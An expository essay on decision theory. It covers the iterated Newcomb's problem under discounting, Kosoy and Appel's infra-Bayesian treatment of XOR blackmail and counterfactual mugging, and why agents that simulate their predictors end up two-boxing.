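Against a predictor that bases its predictions on past choices, an agent gives up k today by one-boxing to find more money in the box later, so the discount factor γ matters. Kosoy and Demski discussed agents that discount steeply but did not give a threshold. The calculation below is not theirs.

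Suppose that the predictor fills the box only if the agent one-boxed on each of the last m rounds, and that the box starts out empty. An agent that always one-boxes gets nothing for the first m rounds and M on every round after that, which is worth

γᵐM + γᵐ⁺¹M + γᵐ⁺²M + … = γᵐM/(1 − γ).

An agent that always two-boxes gets k on every round, which is worth k/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is common to both, so one-boxing throughout is better when

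γᵐ > k/M.

Suppose an agent values a dollar a year from now at 95 cents. If T years pass between encounters, then γ = 0.95ᵀ and the condition becomes 0.95ᵐᵀ > k/M. Only the total wait for the first full box, mT years, matters. With the standard prizes, the condition holds for waits of up to about 135 years. If the visible box holds half a million dollars (k/M = 0.5), it holds for waits of up to about 13.5 years.

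| Rounds needed to fill the box (m) | Lowest γ, k/M = 0.001 | Longest gap | Lowest γ, k/M = 0.5 | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 135 years | 0.50 | 13.5 years |
| 10 | 0.50 | 13.5 years | 0.93 | 16 months |
| 100 | 0.93 | 16 months | 0.993 | 49 days |

With the standard prizes, an agent that meets a last-choice predictor only once a century should still one-box, because a million dollars a hundred years away is worth about $5,900 to it today, more than the $1,000 in the visible box. Discounting favours two-boxing only if the predictor is slow to respond, the encounters are very far apart, or the visible prize is a large fraction of the hidden one. Demski said that his example needed a carefully tuned predictor.

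Constant one-boxing also has to beat the policy of filling the box and then cheating. Consider an agent that has just filled the box. If it takes both boxes now and on every later round, it gets M + k/(1 − γ) in total, compared with M/(1 − γ) for leaving the $1,000 behind each time. Cheating in this way is worse if γM > k. The agent could instead cheat once and then win back the predictor's trust. It would gain k immediately and lose M on each of the next m rounds, so this is worse if

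(γ + γ² + … + γᵐ)M > k.

The same condition applies if the agent repeats the cycle forever. Both conditions hold whenever γᵐ > k/M, because γᵐ is at most γ and is one of the terms in the sum, so an agent patient enough to fill the box is also patient enough not to cheat.

The reverse is not true. Suppose m = 10 and γ = 0.3. A million dollars ten rounds away is worth only $5.90 today, so the agent won't give up $1,000 a round to fill an empty box. But if the box is already full, the agent will keep one-boxing, because the million it would otherwise lose on the next round is worth $300,000 today. Two agents with the same discount factor and predictor can therefore rightly behave differently forever, depending on whether the box started out full.

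These results also depend on how strict the predictor is. If it fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed on at least six of the last ten rounds, a patient agent does best to two-box on four rounds in every ten. The box stays full and the agent averages $1,000,400 a round. Kosoy's conclusion holds only if the agent can't exploit the predictor this way, which she explicitly assumes in one of her models.

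Accuracy and patience can make up for each other. Suppose that m = 1 and the predictor sometimes misreads the last choice, so that it fills the box with probability p after one-boxing and 1 − p after two-boxing. Against an agent with a steady habit, p is its accuracy. One-boxing today raises the chance of a full box next time by 2p − 1, and this is worth γ(2p − 1)M now. The agent should give up k for it if

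p > 1/2 + k/(2γM).

At γ = 1, the threshold is 0.5005, so CDT gives the same threshold here as EDT gives for a single encounter. At γ = 0.01, the predictor has to be right more than 55% of the time.

### Why Kosoy lets γ approach 1

When Kosoy says that an agent "converges" to one-boxing, she means as γ approaches 1. For any fixed m, γᵐ also approaches 1 and eventually exceeds k/M if the visible prize is smaller than the hidden one, so her conclusion does not depend on the threshold.

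Kosoy rejects the alternative of keeping γ fixed and asking what the agent does after a very large number of rounds, because those rounds may hardly matter to the agent. If it mostly cares about the next thousand years, she writes, its success a million years from now makes little difference. At γ = 0.9, the first 44 rounds carry 99% of the total weight, so we could prove that the agent one-boxes from round 1,000 onwards and still know almost nothing about how well it does by its own standards. At γ = 0.999, the rounds after the first thousand carry 37% of the weight, and at γ = 0.9999 they carry 90%. As γ rises, the mistakes an agent makes while learning take up a smaller share of what it cares about.

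Her other reason is that the agents she finds interesting start out ignorant and have to learn. If they discount steeply, "there is no time to learn". This also qualifies the claim that discounting is irrelevant against a perfect predictor. An agent that knows how the predictor works will one-box at any γ, but one that is still learning may care too little about later rounds to give up any reward now for an experiment.

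*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses the same limit. It multiplies the discounted sum of losses by 1 − γ, which keeps the total on the same scale as γ changes. It then takes a family of policies, one for each γ, and examines whether the family becomes optimal as γ approaches 1.

A result about the limit does not settle what an agent with a particular γ should do. An agent with γ = 0.9 is patient enough for a predictor that needs ten rounds to learn, but not for one that needs a hundred. Kosoy is interested in algorithms that receive a lower bound on γ and guarantee better performance as the bound rises, which would tell such an agent more. She accepts that an agent below the threshold should two-box, and Demski agrees as long as the predictor can only learn from past choices. They disagree about a predictor that can also reason about the agent's source code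 and so is likely to get even the first round right.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2005) explains the dispute by arguing that Newcomb's problem is ambiguous between a game played once and a game played many times. He follows Lewis in treating the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which one-boxing corresponds to cooperating. Game theorists recommend defection if the prisoners play once and cooperation if they play an indefinite number of times. Schmidt-Petri concludes that causal decision theorists are right about the single game and that one-boxing is the right answer to the repeated game.

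Woodward, in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects Lewis's claim that the prisoners' dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Emil Badici, who calls Lewis's view the one-problem thesis, holds that Newcomb's problem is enough like a game for two of them together to count as a game. The discount threshold doesn't depend on who is right, because it assumes that the predictor is a fixed rule with no prize of its own to win.

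However, repetition alone doesn't make cooperation the right choice. If one prisoner takes the thousand every time no matter what, the other gains nothing by declining it. Cooperation is worthwhile when the other prisoner responds to earlier moves, for instance by copying the last one. A prisoner who copies behaves like the predictor with m = 1, and the condition for cooperating with him is the same, γ > k/M. Kosoy's slow predictor that reads source code and ignores choices is more like the prisoner who never responds. The learner two-boxes against it however many rounds there are, so the distinction between one round and many can't explain everything Schmidt-Petri uses it to explain.

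He and Kosoy also disagree about the single encounter. Schmidt-Petri thinks it is a well-posed problem in which the agent should take both boxes. Kosoy would first want to know how the agent learned what the predictor does, and if it learned this from earlier encounters, the current one is a round in a longer series. In Arbital's version, nobody plays twice, so the agent would need to have learned about the predictor some other way.

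The game theorists' result depends on the number of rounds being indefinite. If two prisoners know which round is the last, both will take the thousand on that round. Their choices on the round before then can't affect the last one, so they take the thousand there too, and so on back to the start. Demski raised this problem for repeated encounters with a predictor that can foresee the agent two-boxing on the final round. The predictor that only counts past choices does not use future ones. Even if the agent knows which round is the last, two-boxing before then loses it a million on the next round, so a patient agent one-boxes until the final round and then takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

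## Learning about predictors too complex to model fully

An agent can learn about a slow predictor that counts past choices because one of its hypotheses can describe the predictor's whole rule. It can't use a hypothesis that fully describes a predictor that simulates the agent exactly. The agent has to compute what each of its many hypotheses implies, so each one must take less computing than the agent as a whole, and an exact simulation of the agent takes at least as much.

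### When every hypothesis is false

Learning theorists call an environment non-realizable for an agent if none of the agent's hypotheses describes it exactly. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over its hypotheses and shifts it towards those that predict well. As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP, the learner's predictions are guaranteed to converge to what actually happens if one of its hypotheses is true, but otherwise only under strong assumptions that she thinks the real world doesn't meet. In her view, a Bayesian agent is certain from the start that the world is simple enough for it to compute, so no amount of evidence can change that belief.

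A bigger computer doesn't obviously let an agent model its predictor fully. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, imagine Alice and Bob playing a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false. He could enlarge the class, but doing well against the larger class may take a strategy outside that one too. Brittany Gelb argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that non-realizable environments, meaning those outside the agent's hypothesis class, are the most realistic kind, given how much computation it would take to describe the real world.

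This difficulty does not arise in the iterated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because the simple hypothesis that one-boxing fills the box is enough. Other games with an equally good predictor lack such a simple hypothesis.

### Incomplete models and the worst case

Kosoy's remedy is to let a hypothesis cover only part of the environment. Suppose the agent observes an endless sequence of bits. One incomplete model is that every even-numbered bit is zero. This model leaves the odd-numbered bits open, so they could follow any pattern, even one that no computer can calculate.

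Mathematically, this model is the set of all probability distributions under which the even-numbered bits are certain to be zero. The set is convex, which means that any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it. A Bayesian could average over the set, but the result would be a single distribution with definite probabilities for the odd-numbered bits, so the agent would again be claiming to know something it doesn't.

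Without those probabilities, the agent can't calculate an ordinary expected reward. It instead values each act by the lowest expected reward that the model allows. If h(x) is the set of distributions that model h allows after act x, the value of x is

v(x) = min E[reward], taken over the distributions in h(x),

and the agent chooses the act with the highest v(x). Aryal and colleagues illustrate the rule with a gambling machine that has two levers. The first pays out with a probability somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism sets both probabilities afresh each time. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent pulls the second lever. It keeps doing so even if the first has paid more often for a long time, because the mechanism might be luring it.

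Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, combines this rule with Bayesian learning. The agent assigns a probability to each of several incomplete models and averages their worst cases. It can learn because evidence can favour one model over another. If every model contains just one distribution, the theory reduces to ordinary Bayesianism.

Planning for the worst case can lead to worse results when that case is unlikely. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the lever that gives a reward more often may also carry a small chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99% of the simulated worlds had this trap, a Bayesian agent that gave the trap a 1% prior probability had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent's rate was 4%, the same as for a Bayesian with the correct prior. But when 1% of the worlds had the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median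 regret was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior.

### Iterated XOR blackmail

The case that Kosoy used to show the value of incomplete models is XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. He may send a letter demanding $1,000, and he sends it only if exactly one of these statements is true:

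- the house has termites and the agent will not pay;
- the house has no termites and the agent will pay.

("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The agent knows the rule. Someone who pays after receiving the letter never finds termites, and someone who refuses always does. Under EDT, the agent pays, because paying is evidence of a $1,000 loss and refusing is evidence of a $1,000,000 loss. Under CDT, she refuses, because paying can't remove termites.

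Now suppose that the game repeats and that termites strike on 1% of rounds.

| | Agent always refuses | Agent always pays |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a letter | 1% | 99% |
| Termites after a letter | always | never |
| Termites without a letter | never | always |
| Average cost per round | $10,000 | $10,990 |

Refusing costs $990 less per round. But a learner that compares only its two responses to a letter will pay, because paying appears to save $999,000. This comparison leaves out the effect of the learner's own policy, which determines how often letters come. The usual reinforcement learning models can't express this effect, because in those models only past actions can affect an observation.

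In the comments on Finnveden's post, Kosoy compared two incomplete models of the game. In the first, Φ₁, termites strike on 1% of rounds whatever the agent and the letter-writer do. The model does not specify when letters arrive. An agent that refuses to pay loses $10,000 a round on average, however many letters come. An agent that pays could lose $11,000 a round on average, if a letter came every time. Refusing therefore gives the best guarantee under Φ₁, which is −$10,000. This argument requires Φ₁ to describe the overall rate of termites, because the rate after a letter is 0% for an agent that pays and 100% for one that refuses.

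The second model, Φ₂, is that paying prevents termites. This is causally false, but nothing the agent observes will contradict it. Φ₂ does not specify whether a letter will come. In the worst case, no letter comes, the agent has no chance to pay, and termites strike every time, so the best guarantee under Φ₂ is −$1,000,000. In general, if termites strike with probability t and do damage c, Φ₁ guarantees −tc and Φ₂ only −c.

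The agent doesn't have to decide which model is right, because several incomplete models can be true of the same environment, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. An agent that learns well under all of them will average at least about as much as the highest of their guarantees, which here is −$10,000 a round. A payer averages −$10,990, so the agent has to refuse almost every time. Refusing also earns far more than the −$1,000,000 that Φ₂ guarantees, so Φ₂ doesn't affect what the agent ends up doing.

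An agent that has always refused has seen letters on only 1% of rounds, so it might adopt a more tempting but false model, in which letters stay this rare whatever it does and termites strike only after a refusal. Under this model, paying would cost just $10 a round on average, so the agent may well try it. But once it is set to pay, letters arrive on 99% of rounds, and each one is 99 times more likely under the letter-writer's real rule than under the false model. The agent can discover its mistake after two or three letters, whereas an agent that received only one letter in its life never could.

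### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100 = $499,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying just costs $100. Both CDT and EDT recommend refusing.

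Kosoy wrote in 2019 that incomplete models could not solve this problem, even if it repeats. The models she had in mind relate an agent's actions to what it then observes. On heads, an agent that experiments by paying loses $100 and sees no benefit. On tails, it may or may not receive $1,000,000, but it has made no choice that could explain the difference. The payment depends on the choice it would have made if the coin had landed heads, and this was "not in the space of models at all". She did not see how any agent could learn it from observation.

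An agent that paid for long stretches and refused for long stretches would notice that it received money only during the stretches when it paid. It might conclude that the predictor was rewarding earlier payments. A patient agent that believed this would pay, but only by luck, because the hypothesis is false. A learning guarantee applies only if the agent has a true hypothesis.

If the agent can precommit before the toss, the difficulty goes away, because committing is an act that the agent can perform on any round, however the coin then lands. The agent can then test the predictor's rule by comparing the rounds on which it committed to paying, which bring in $499,950 on average, with the rounds on which it didn't, which bring in nothing.

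Demski worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough and be stuck with them forever. Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire after a finite time. Demski hoped for a solution without an arbitrary cutoff, and Kosoy thought the agent might be able to choose its own. She did not claim that every sophisticated agent needs this ability, because she was not convinced that every such agent should be able to solve counterfactual mugging.

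### Treating a false forecast as impossible

By the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy and Appel had found a way to do without precommitment. They introduced a new kind of hypothesis, in which the predictor writes down a forecast that the agent can't see. The hypothesis doesn't specify the forecast, but it includes a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever proves the forecast wrong. No observation will contradict this rule, since a perfect predictor is never wrong. The agent plans for the worst case, and an infinite reward can't be the worst case, so it plans as if every forecast were correct.

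With the ordinary opaque box, one-boxing would falsify a forecast of two-boxing, so the worst case for an agent that one-boxes is a correct forecast and a reward of M. Two-boxing guarantees only k, so the agent one-boxes. In a later version of the theory, a false forecast leads to a contradiction instead of a reward. The hypothesis then allows no distribution, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the agent makes the same choice.

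The method also works for counterfactual mugging if the predictor makes its forecast before the coin toss. Suppose the agent would pay but the predictor has forecast a refusal. Half the time the coin lands heads, and the agent pays, proves the forecast wrong and receives the infinite reward. Its expected reward is therefore infinite, so this is not the worst case. The worst case for an agent that pays is a correct forecast, with an expected reward of $499,950, compared with $0 for an agent that refuses.

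The agent also has to stick to this policy after it sees heads. If it ignored tails at that point, it would compare −$100 with $0 and refuse. Kosoy and Appel's rule for updating on evidence prevents this by adding a constant for what the agent's policy was worth in the branch that didn't happen. For an agent that pays, this constant is $500,000, half of $1,000,000. The heads branch also keeps its original weight of one half, so paying is still worth $500,000 − $50 and refusing is still worth $0.

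Kosoy told AXRP that an agent that faces problems of this kind repeatedly will converge to the payoff of the policy that was best in advance, provided that the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis and the problem meets a condition called pseudocausality.

### Pseudocausality and the transparent boxes

Roughly, a problem is pseudocausal if the agent's results don't depend on what it would do in situations that have no chance of arising. More exactly, a problem is pseudocausal if any two policies A and B lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities whenever an agent following A has no chance of reaching a situation where B would have it act differently.

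The condition allows an outcome to depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise, as long as the situation could have arisen. Counterfactual mugging qualifies because the coin had a one-half probability of landing heads. XOR blackmail qualifies because agents who pay and agents who refuse both sometimes get a letter.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes can violate pseudocausality. In Drescher's version, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. A "leaver" would leave the $1,000 behind, and a "taker" would take both boxes. If both agents would pick up the $1,000 when the other box is empty, they differ only when both boxes are full, which the taker never sees if the predictor is perfect. Pseudocausality would then require them to get the same results, but the leaver gets M and the taker gets k.

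The infra-Bayesian agent therefore has no reason to be a leaver. Even if it is one, the hypothesis allows the predictor to forecast that it would take both boxes and to leave one of them empty. The agent then never faces two full boxes, so it can't prove the forecast wrong. Its worst case is k, the same as a taker's.

Now make the predictor slightly worse. With a small probability ε it fills the box whatever it expects the agent to do. A taker now sometimes sees two full boxes, so the problem is pseudocausal. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that a leaver would take both boxes, the leaver proves it wrong with probability ε, which rules this out as the worst case. The guarantees become

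M for a leaver, and k + εM for a taker.

At ε = 0.01 these are $1,000,000 and $11,000. So a worst-case planner that is indifferent when the predictor is perfect strongly prefers to leave the $1,000 when the predictor is occasionally wrong.

It may seem suspicious that any ε above zero is enough, even one in a trillion. This comes from the infinite reward, which outweighs everything however unlikely it is. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a gentler method, in which the agent minimises losses and a contradicted branch simply drops out of the total. The size of ε then matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that, in the agent's worst case, the predictor wrongly forecasts that a leaver would take both boxes on m rounds. Each of these rounds costs the leaver nearly M, but each also has a probability ε of producing a contradiction. The expected damage is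 therefore at most about

m(1 − ε)ᵐM.

This is largest when m is close to 1/ε. At ε = 0.01 the maximum is about 37M, however long the game lasts, so over 10,000 rounds it averages less than 0.4% of M per round. At ε = 0.001 the maximum is about 368M, and the agent needs roughly ten times as many rounds to bring the average down to the same level, while at ε = 0 there is no upper limit.

The worst-case rule does find the best policy if the predictor instead fills the $1,000,000 box only when it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box empty. A perfect predictor can't show an empty box to an agent that would do this, because the agent would leave the $1,000 and prove the forecast wrong. The agent therefore always finds both boxes full and can take $1,001,000. Strictly, this problem is not pseudocausal either, because the agent's reward depends on what it would do in a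 situation it never reaches, but Kosoy calls such problems effectively pseudocausal because the rule still works.

In the full-box version with a perfect predictor, the agent could supply the noise itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intends. In Kosoy's model, the predictor forecasts the intended action, then a biased coin occasionally reverses the action and the box is filled or left empty to match. The agent loses a little by acting randomly, but many learning algorithms need some randomness anyway to explore. Another option is to give impossible situations infinitesimal probabilities, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. Kosoy called both solutions "a little hacky" and thought one could also accept pseudocausality as a limit on which problems an agent should be expected to solve.

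### Theorems and claims

The learning guarantees of 2025 and 2026 are about incomplete models in general, not Newcomb's problem in particular. They measure regret against the best guarantee available under a true model. If V is that guarantee per round, then regret after n rounds is

nV − (expected total reward).

Appel and Kosoy let the environment choose any distribution the model permits and change its choice in response to everything the agent has done. For one large family of models, robust linear bandits, they prove that an agent can keep its regret over n rounds to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. So with 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round is a tenth as large. They prove a similar bound for tasks that unfold over several steps, where the best earlier result was about n^(2/3).

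They also show which families of models an agent can learn. This depends on how much reward the agent might be losing while its observations don't yet let it tell the models apart. If this amount shrinks fast enough as observations become more precise, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, its average shortfall in reward goes to zero at a useful rate. If the amount shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve this.

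XOR blackmail appears to fit the linear family, although Appel and Kosoy do not discuss it. The agent's act on each round would be its rule for answering letters, and the outcome would be everything that then happens. Φ₁ fixes one linear feature of the outcome, the probability of termites. Choosing a rule before the letter arrives amounts to a commitment for that round, so this setup assumes part of what precommitment was meant to provide.

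Appel and Kosoy's algorithms may take impractically long to run. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which an agent can achieve √n regret in polynomial time, so the computation grows only moderately with the size of the problem. In this case, acts and outcomes are points in a ball, and each model is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. No algorithm can improve on √n regret here by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so computer scientists do not expect them to have efficient algorithms.

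For predictors specifically, *Formalizing Newcombian problems* comes with a proof that bounds how much an environment's wrong forecasts can hurt the agent in pseudocausal problems repeated over n episodes. Each harmful episode reduces the environment's remaining probability by at least a fixed fraction, as in the calculation with ε, so the average harm vanishes as n grows.

Other claims have less support. Kosoy's solution to iterated XOR blackmail was a short argument in a comment, introduced with "I believe". She also told AXRP that she thought it should be possible to prove that infra-Bayesian agents playing against each other converge to rationalizable strategies, which are strategies that make sense given some reasonable belief about the other players. She had not yet developed the idea.

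Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement-learning agent, and it one-boxes whenever the predictor is accurate enough. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. They also report that their regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of rounds, so the bounds do not show that the average shortfall shrinks with experience.

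## When the agent can work out the prediction

An agent with much more computing power than its predictor may be able to work out the prediction without learning from experience. If it has the predictor's source code, it can run the same calculation before it chooses. Gary Drescher saw that this ability could cost the agent a million dollars. Vladimir Slepnev published Drescher's problem on LessWrong in 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*, calling it "agent simulates predictor".

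Drescher's target was updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT. A UDT agent picks the policy that would have the best results if its algorithm produced that policy, counting everything that depends on the algorithm's output. It takes one box against an ordinary predictor.

### How the agent ends up with an empty box

In the earlier example, the program had an hour on a large machine, and the predictor had a laptop, one minute and the program's source code. If the program also has the predictor's source code, it can easily repeat the laptop's minute of work.

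1. The program repeats the predictor's calculation and obtains the forecast.
2. It now gives that forecast probability 1. The probability stays at 1 whether the program supposes that it will one-box or supposes that it will two-box.
3. If the forecast is one-boxing, the program compares M with M + k. If the forecast is two-boxing, it compares $0 with k. Two-boxing is better by k either way, so it takes both boxes.
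4. The predictor can foresee all this without knowing which forecast the program will obtain, because both lead to the same choice. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The program gets $1,000. Both the predictor's forecast and the program's calculation of it were correct. The predictor reasons about the program without running it, so there is no infinite regress in which each side runs a copy of the other running a copy of itself.

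In Drescher's transparent-box variant, an agent following UDT or FDT leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, because it evaluates policies as if it had not yet looked into the boxes. This doesn't help when the agent works out the prediction by reasoning, because it also has to reason to evaluate policies.

### Why more computing power makes the agent poorer

If the program has ten seconds instead of an hour, it can't repeat the laptop's minute of computation. It can still reason that the predictor has its source code and will probably foresee its decision, so it takes one box. If the predictor is right about such programs 99% of the time, the program with ten seconds expects $990,000, while the program with an hour gets $1,000.

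In most decisions, free information can't make an agent worse off on average, because the agent can always ignore it. The faster program could also ignore the forecast, but it doesn't, because once it has the forecast, taking both boxes guarantees an extra $1,000. The predictor predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty. A program with the same hour of computing time but an instruction to take one box would get the million.

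In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski traces this kind of difficulty to a difference in viewpoint. Someone outside the problem can put different programs into it and see that the one-boxing programs earn more. The agent is inside the problem and sees the facts as fixed. Once it has calculated what is in the box, it has trouble making sense of the idea that the contents would have been different if it had been a different program.

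### A version with formal proofs

In the proof-based version of the problem, the predictor has little time but can still be sure of what a faster program will do, because it uses stronger axioms. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The predictor reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA never proves anything false.

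The agent follows a rule much like the proof-based UDT described in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof, or both boxes if it finds none. The predictor searches through ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and it fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box.

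Because the predictor's search is limited, PA can establish the result simply by writing out every step of it. There are two cases.

- If the predictor fills the box, PA can prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. This is the first thing the agent looks for, so it takes both boxes.
- If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that one-boxing pays nothing. The agent finds no proof of anything better, so it takes both boxes.

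This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The predictor needs the stronger axioms because the second case relies on PA not proving something false, such as that two-boxing pays $1,001,000 when the box is empty. ZFC can prove that PA is reliable, which PA itself cannot prove.

If the agent and predictor swap proof methods, the result reverses. The agent now searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and the predictor searches PA proofs with no such limit. The agent can prove from its axioms that whatever the predictor proves is true, and that PA can work out the result of the agent's own limited search. It can therefore prove that it will one-box if and only if the predictor proves that it will. It follows that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and the agent finds no proof of anything better. It takes one box, the predictor finds a proof that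 it does, and the box is full. This agent can do less computing than its predictor but has grounds for trusting it, and it earns a thousand times as much as the other agent.

The agent that two-boxes can prove that one-boxing pays $0, but a program that predictably one-boxed would have received the million. One could defend the agent because PA doesn't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so the agent has no general reason to expect a correct forecast. Soares and Fallenstein warn that proof-based UDT finds the best policy only if the agent can prove that the policy leads to a good outcome. They expect the agent to lack such proofs in some cases where others are searching for proofs about what it will do.

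The predictor's advantage in axioms can be much smaller than the gap between PA and ZFC. A comment on another Demski post, *Predictable Exploration*, describes a predictor that reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent.

### A version with logical inductors

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market where each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Roughly, the algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy could make unlimited profits at limited risk. The claim that a program will take one box is a statement about the result of a calculation, so it has a price long before anyone runs the program.

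Demski used logical inductors to restate the agent-simulates-predictor problem. He didn't have to give the predictor and the agent different axioms, because a logical inductor with enough computing power learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. They differ only in how long they run the inductor, with the predictor running it for T₁ steps and the agent for T₂ steps, where T₂ is much larger.

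Let b be the probability the predictor assigns to one-boxing after its T₁ steps. Demski suggests that the predictor could either fill the box if b is at least 0.95 or put in bM, an amount proportional to b. The agent can calculate b exactly, since T₁ steps take only a small part of its time. Under the proportional rule, one-boxing pays bM and two-boxing pays bM + k. An agent that treats b as fixed therefore takes both boxes. As the inductor learns this, b falls towards zero and the agent's payoff towards $1,000.

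Demski considers an endless sequence of Newcomb problems in which the agent and the predictor have more and more computing time. The predictor isn't accurate at first, but if the agent settles on one-boxing or on two-boxing, the predictor eventually forecasts its choice correctly every time. The agent tries to do well only on the current problem, so the sequence is not a repeated game and the discount factor γ plays no part. The inductor learns from the other problems only by learning from calculations it has finished.

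### Why random exploration doesn't help

An agent that compares the expected payoffs of its acts needs an estimate even for the acts it doesn't intend to take. But it has no estimate for an act it gives probability zero. The player in Hoang's analysis who is certain of her choice is in the same position. Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem for EDT in a deterministic world, where an agent with a good enough description of itself would know in advance what it will do.

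An agent can also be stuck with a false estimate. Suppose it can choose between an option worth 5 and one worth 10, but believes the second is worth −10. It never chooses the second option, so it never finds out that the belief is false.

One solution is to add exploration steps, in which the agent occasionally takes an action to learn its result. According to *Musings on Exploration*, an agent based on a logical inductor takes any action once it is sufficiently certain that it won't take it. Proof-based agents have something similar built in. If PA could prove that such an agent won't take a certain action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best possible payoff, because anything follows from a contradiction. The agent would then take the action.

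In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, exploration leads the agent to two-box. Suppose the agent explores 1% of the time, and a calculation that the predictor has no time to carry out determines when. The predictor fills the box if it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 0.95.

| The agent's habit | Payoff from the habitual act | Payoff from exploring the other act |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
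| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $0 |

If the agent usually one-boxes, the predictor predicts one-boxing with 99% confidence and always fills the box. It can't tell when the agent is about to explore, so the box is also full on the rare occasions when the agent takes both. The agent sees that two-boxing pays $1,000 more and switches. The predictor then leaves the box empty. When the agent now explores one-boxing, it gets nothing, which seems to confirm that it was right to switch.

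The habit of one-boxing pays $999,000 more than the habit of two-boxing. But the agent compares a habitual act with an exploratory one, and this comparison favours two-boxing by $1,000 whatever its habit is. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a post on logical inductors, also concludes that an agent that explores this way will two-box. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski argues that random exploration shows an agent only what happens when it takes an act unpredictably, but the million depends on the predictor foreseeing the act.

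A simple calculation, which is not Demski's, shows how much this depends on the predictor missing every exploration step. Suppose that it foresees a fraction u of them and adjusts the box to match. Exploring two-boxing then pays (1 − u)M + k on average, compared with M for habitual one-boxing. Exploring one-boxing pays uM on average, compared with k for habitual two-boxing. One-boxing looks better in both comparisons if

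uM > k.

With the standard prizes, the predictor therefore has to foresee just over one exploration step in a thousand. However, this foresight only helps an agent that doesn't use the forecast. If the agent calculates the forecast first, it can tell when the box is full and when it is empty. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, so the agent still learns to take both boxes.

The trouble also arises when the predictor has about as much computing power as the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between an EDT agent based on a logical inductor and a similarly powerful player that tries to imitate it. Even if the agent starts by cooperating, it learns to defect, because its random defections are uncorrelated with what the imitator does and defecting therefore appears better. The post also describes a more practical problem: an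 agent that makes many decisions will eventually explore an act that turns out to be disastrous.

### A bargaining game

Soares and Fallenstein use a game of Slepnev's to show that a second player can exploit the same weakness. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

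The agent, which uses UDT, can fully simulate the human, while the human knows only that the agent is very good at prediction. The human reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because $1 is better than nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent writes 1 and gets $1, despite being the better predictor. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent in detail gives him a kind of "epistemic high ground".

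The human is in much the same position as the predictor with the laptop. He doesn't have to run the agent's program, because he knows enough about how it decides to see that it will give the best reply to whatever he writes. For any number x from 0 to 9, the best reply is 10 − x. He writes 9 rather than 10 because the agent would gain nothing by cooperating if he wrote 10.

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* describes this kind of advantage using "logical time". If a player decides after very little thought, others can work out the decision and take it into account. A player who first works out everyone else's decision has to take those decisions as given. The human therefore in effect moves first, even if the two players write their numbers at the same moment.

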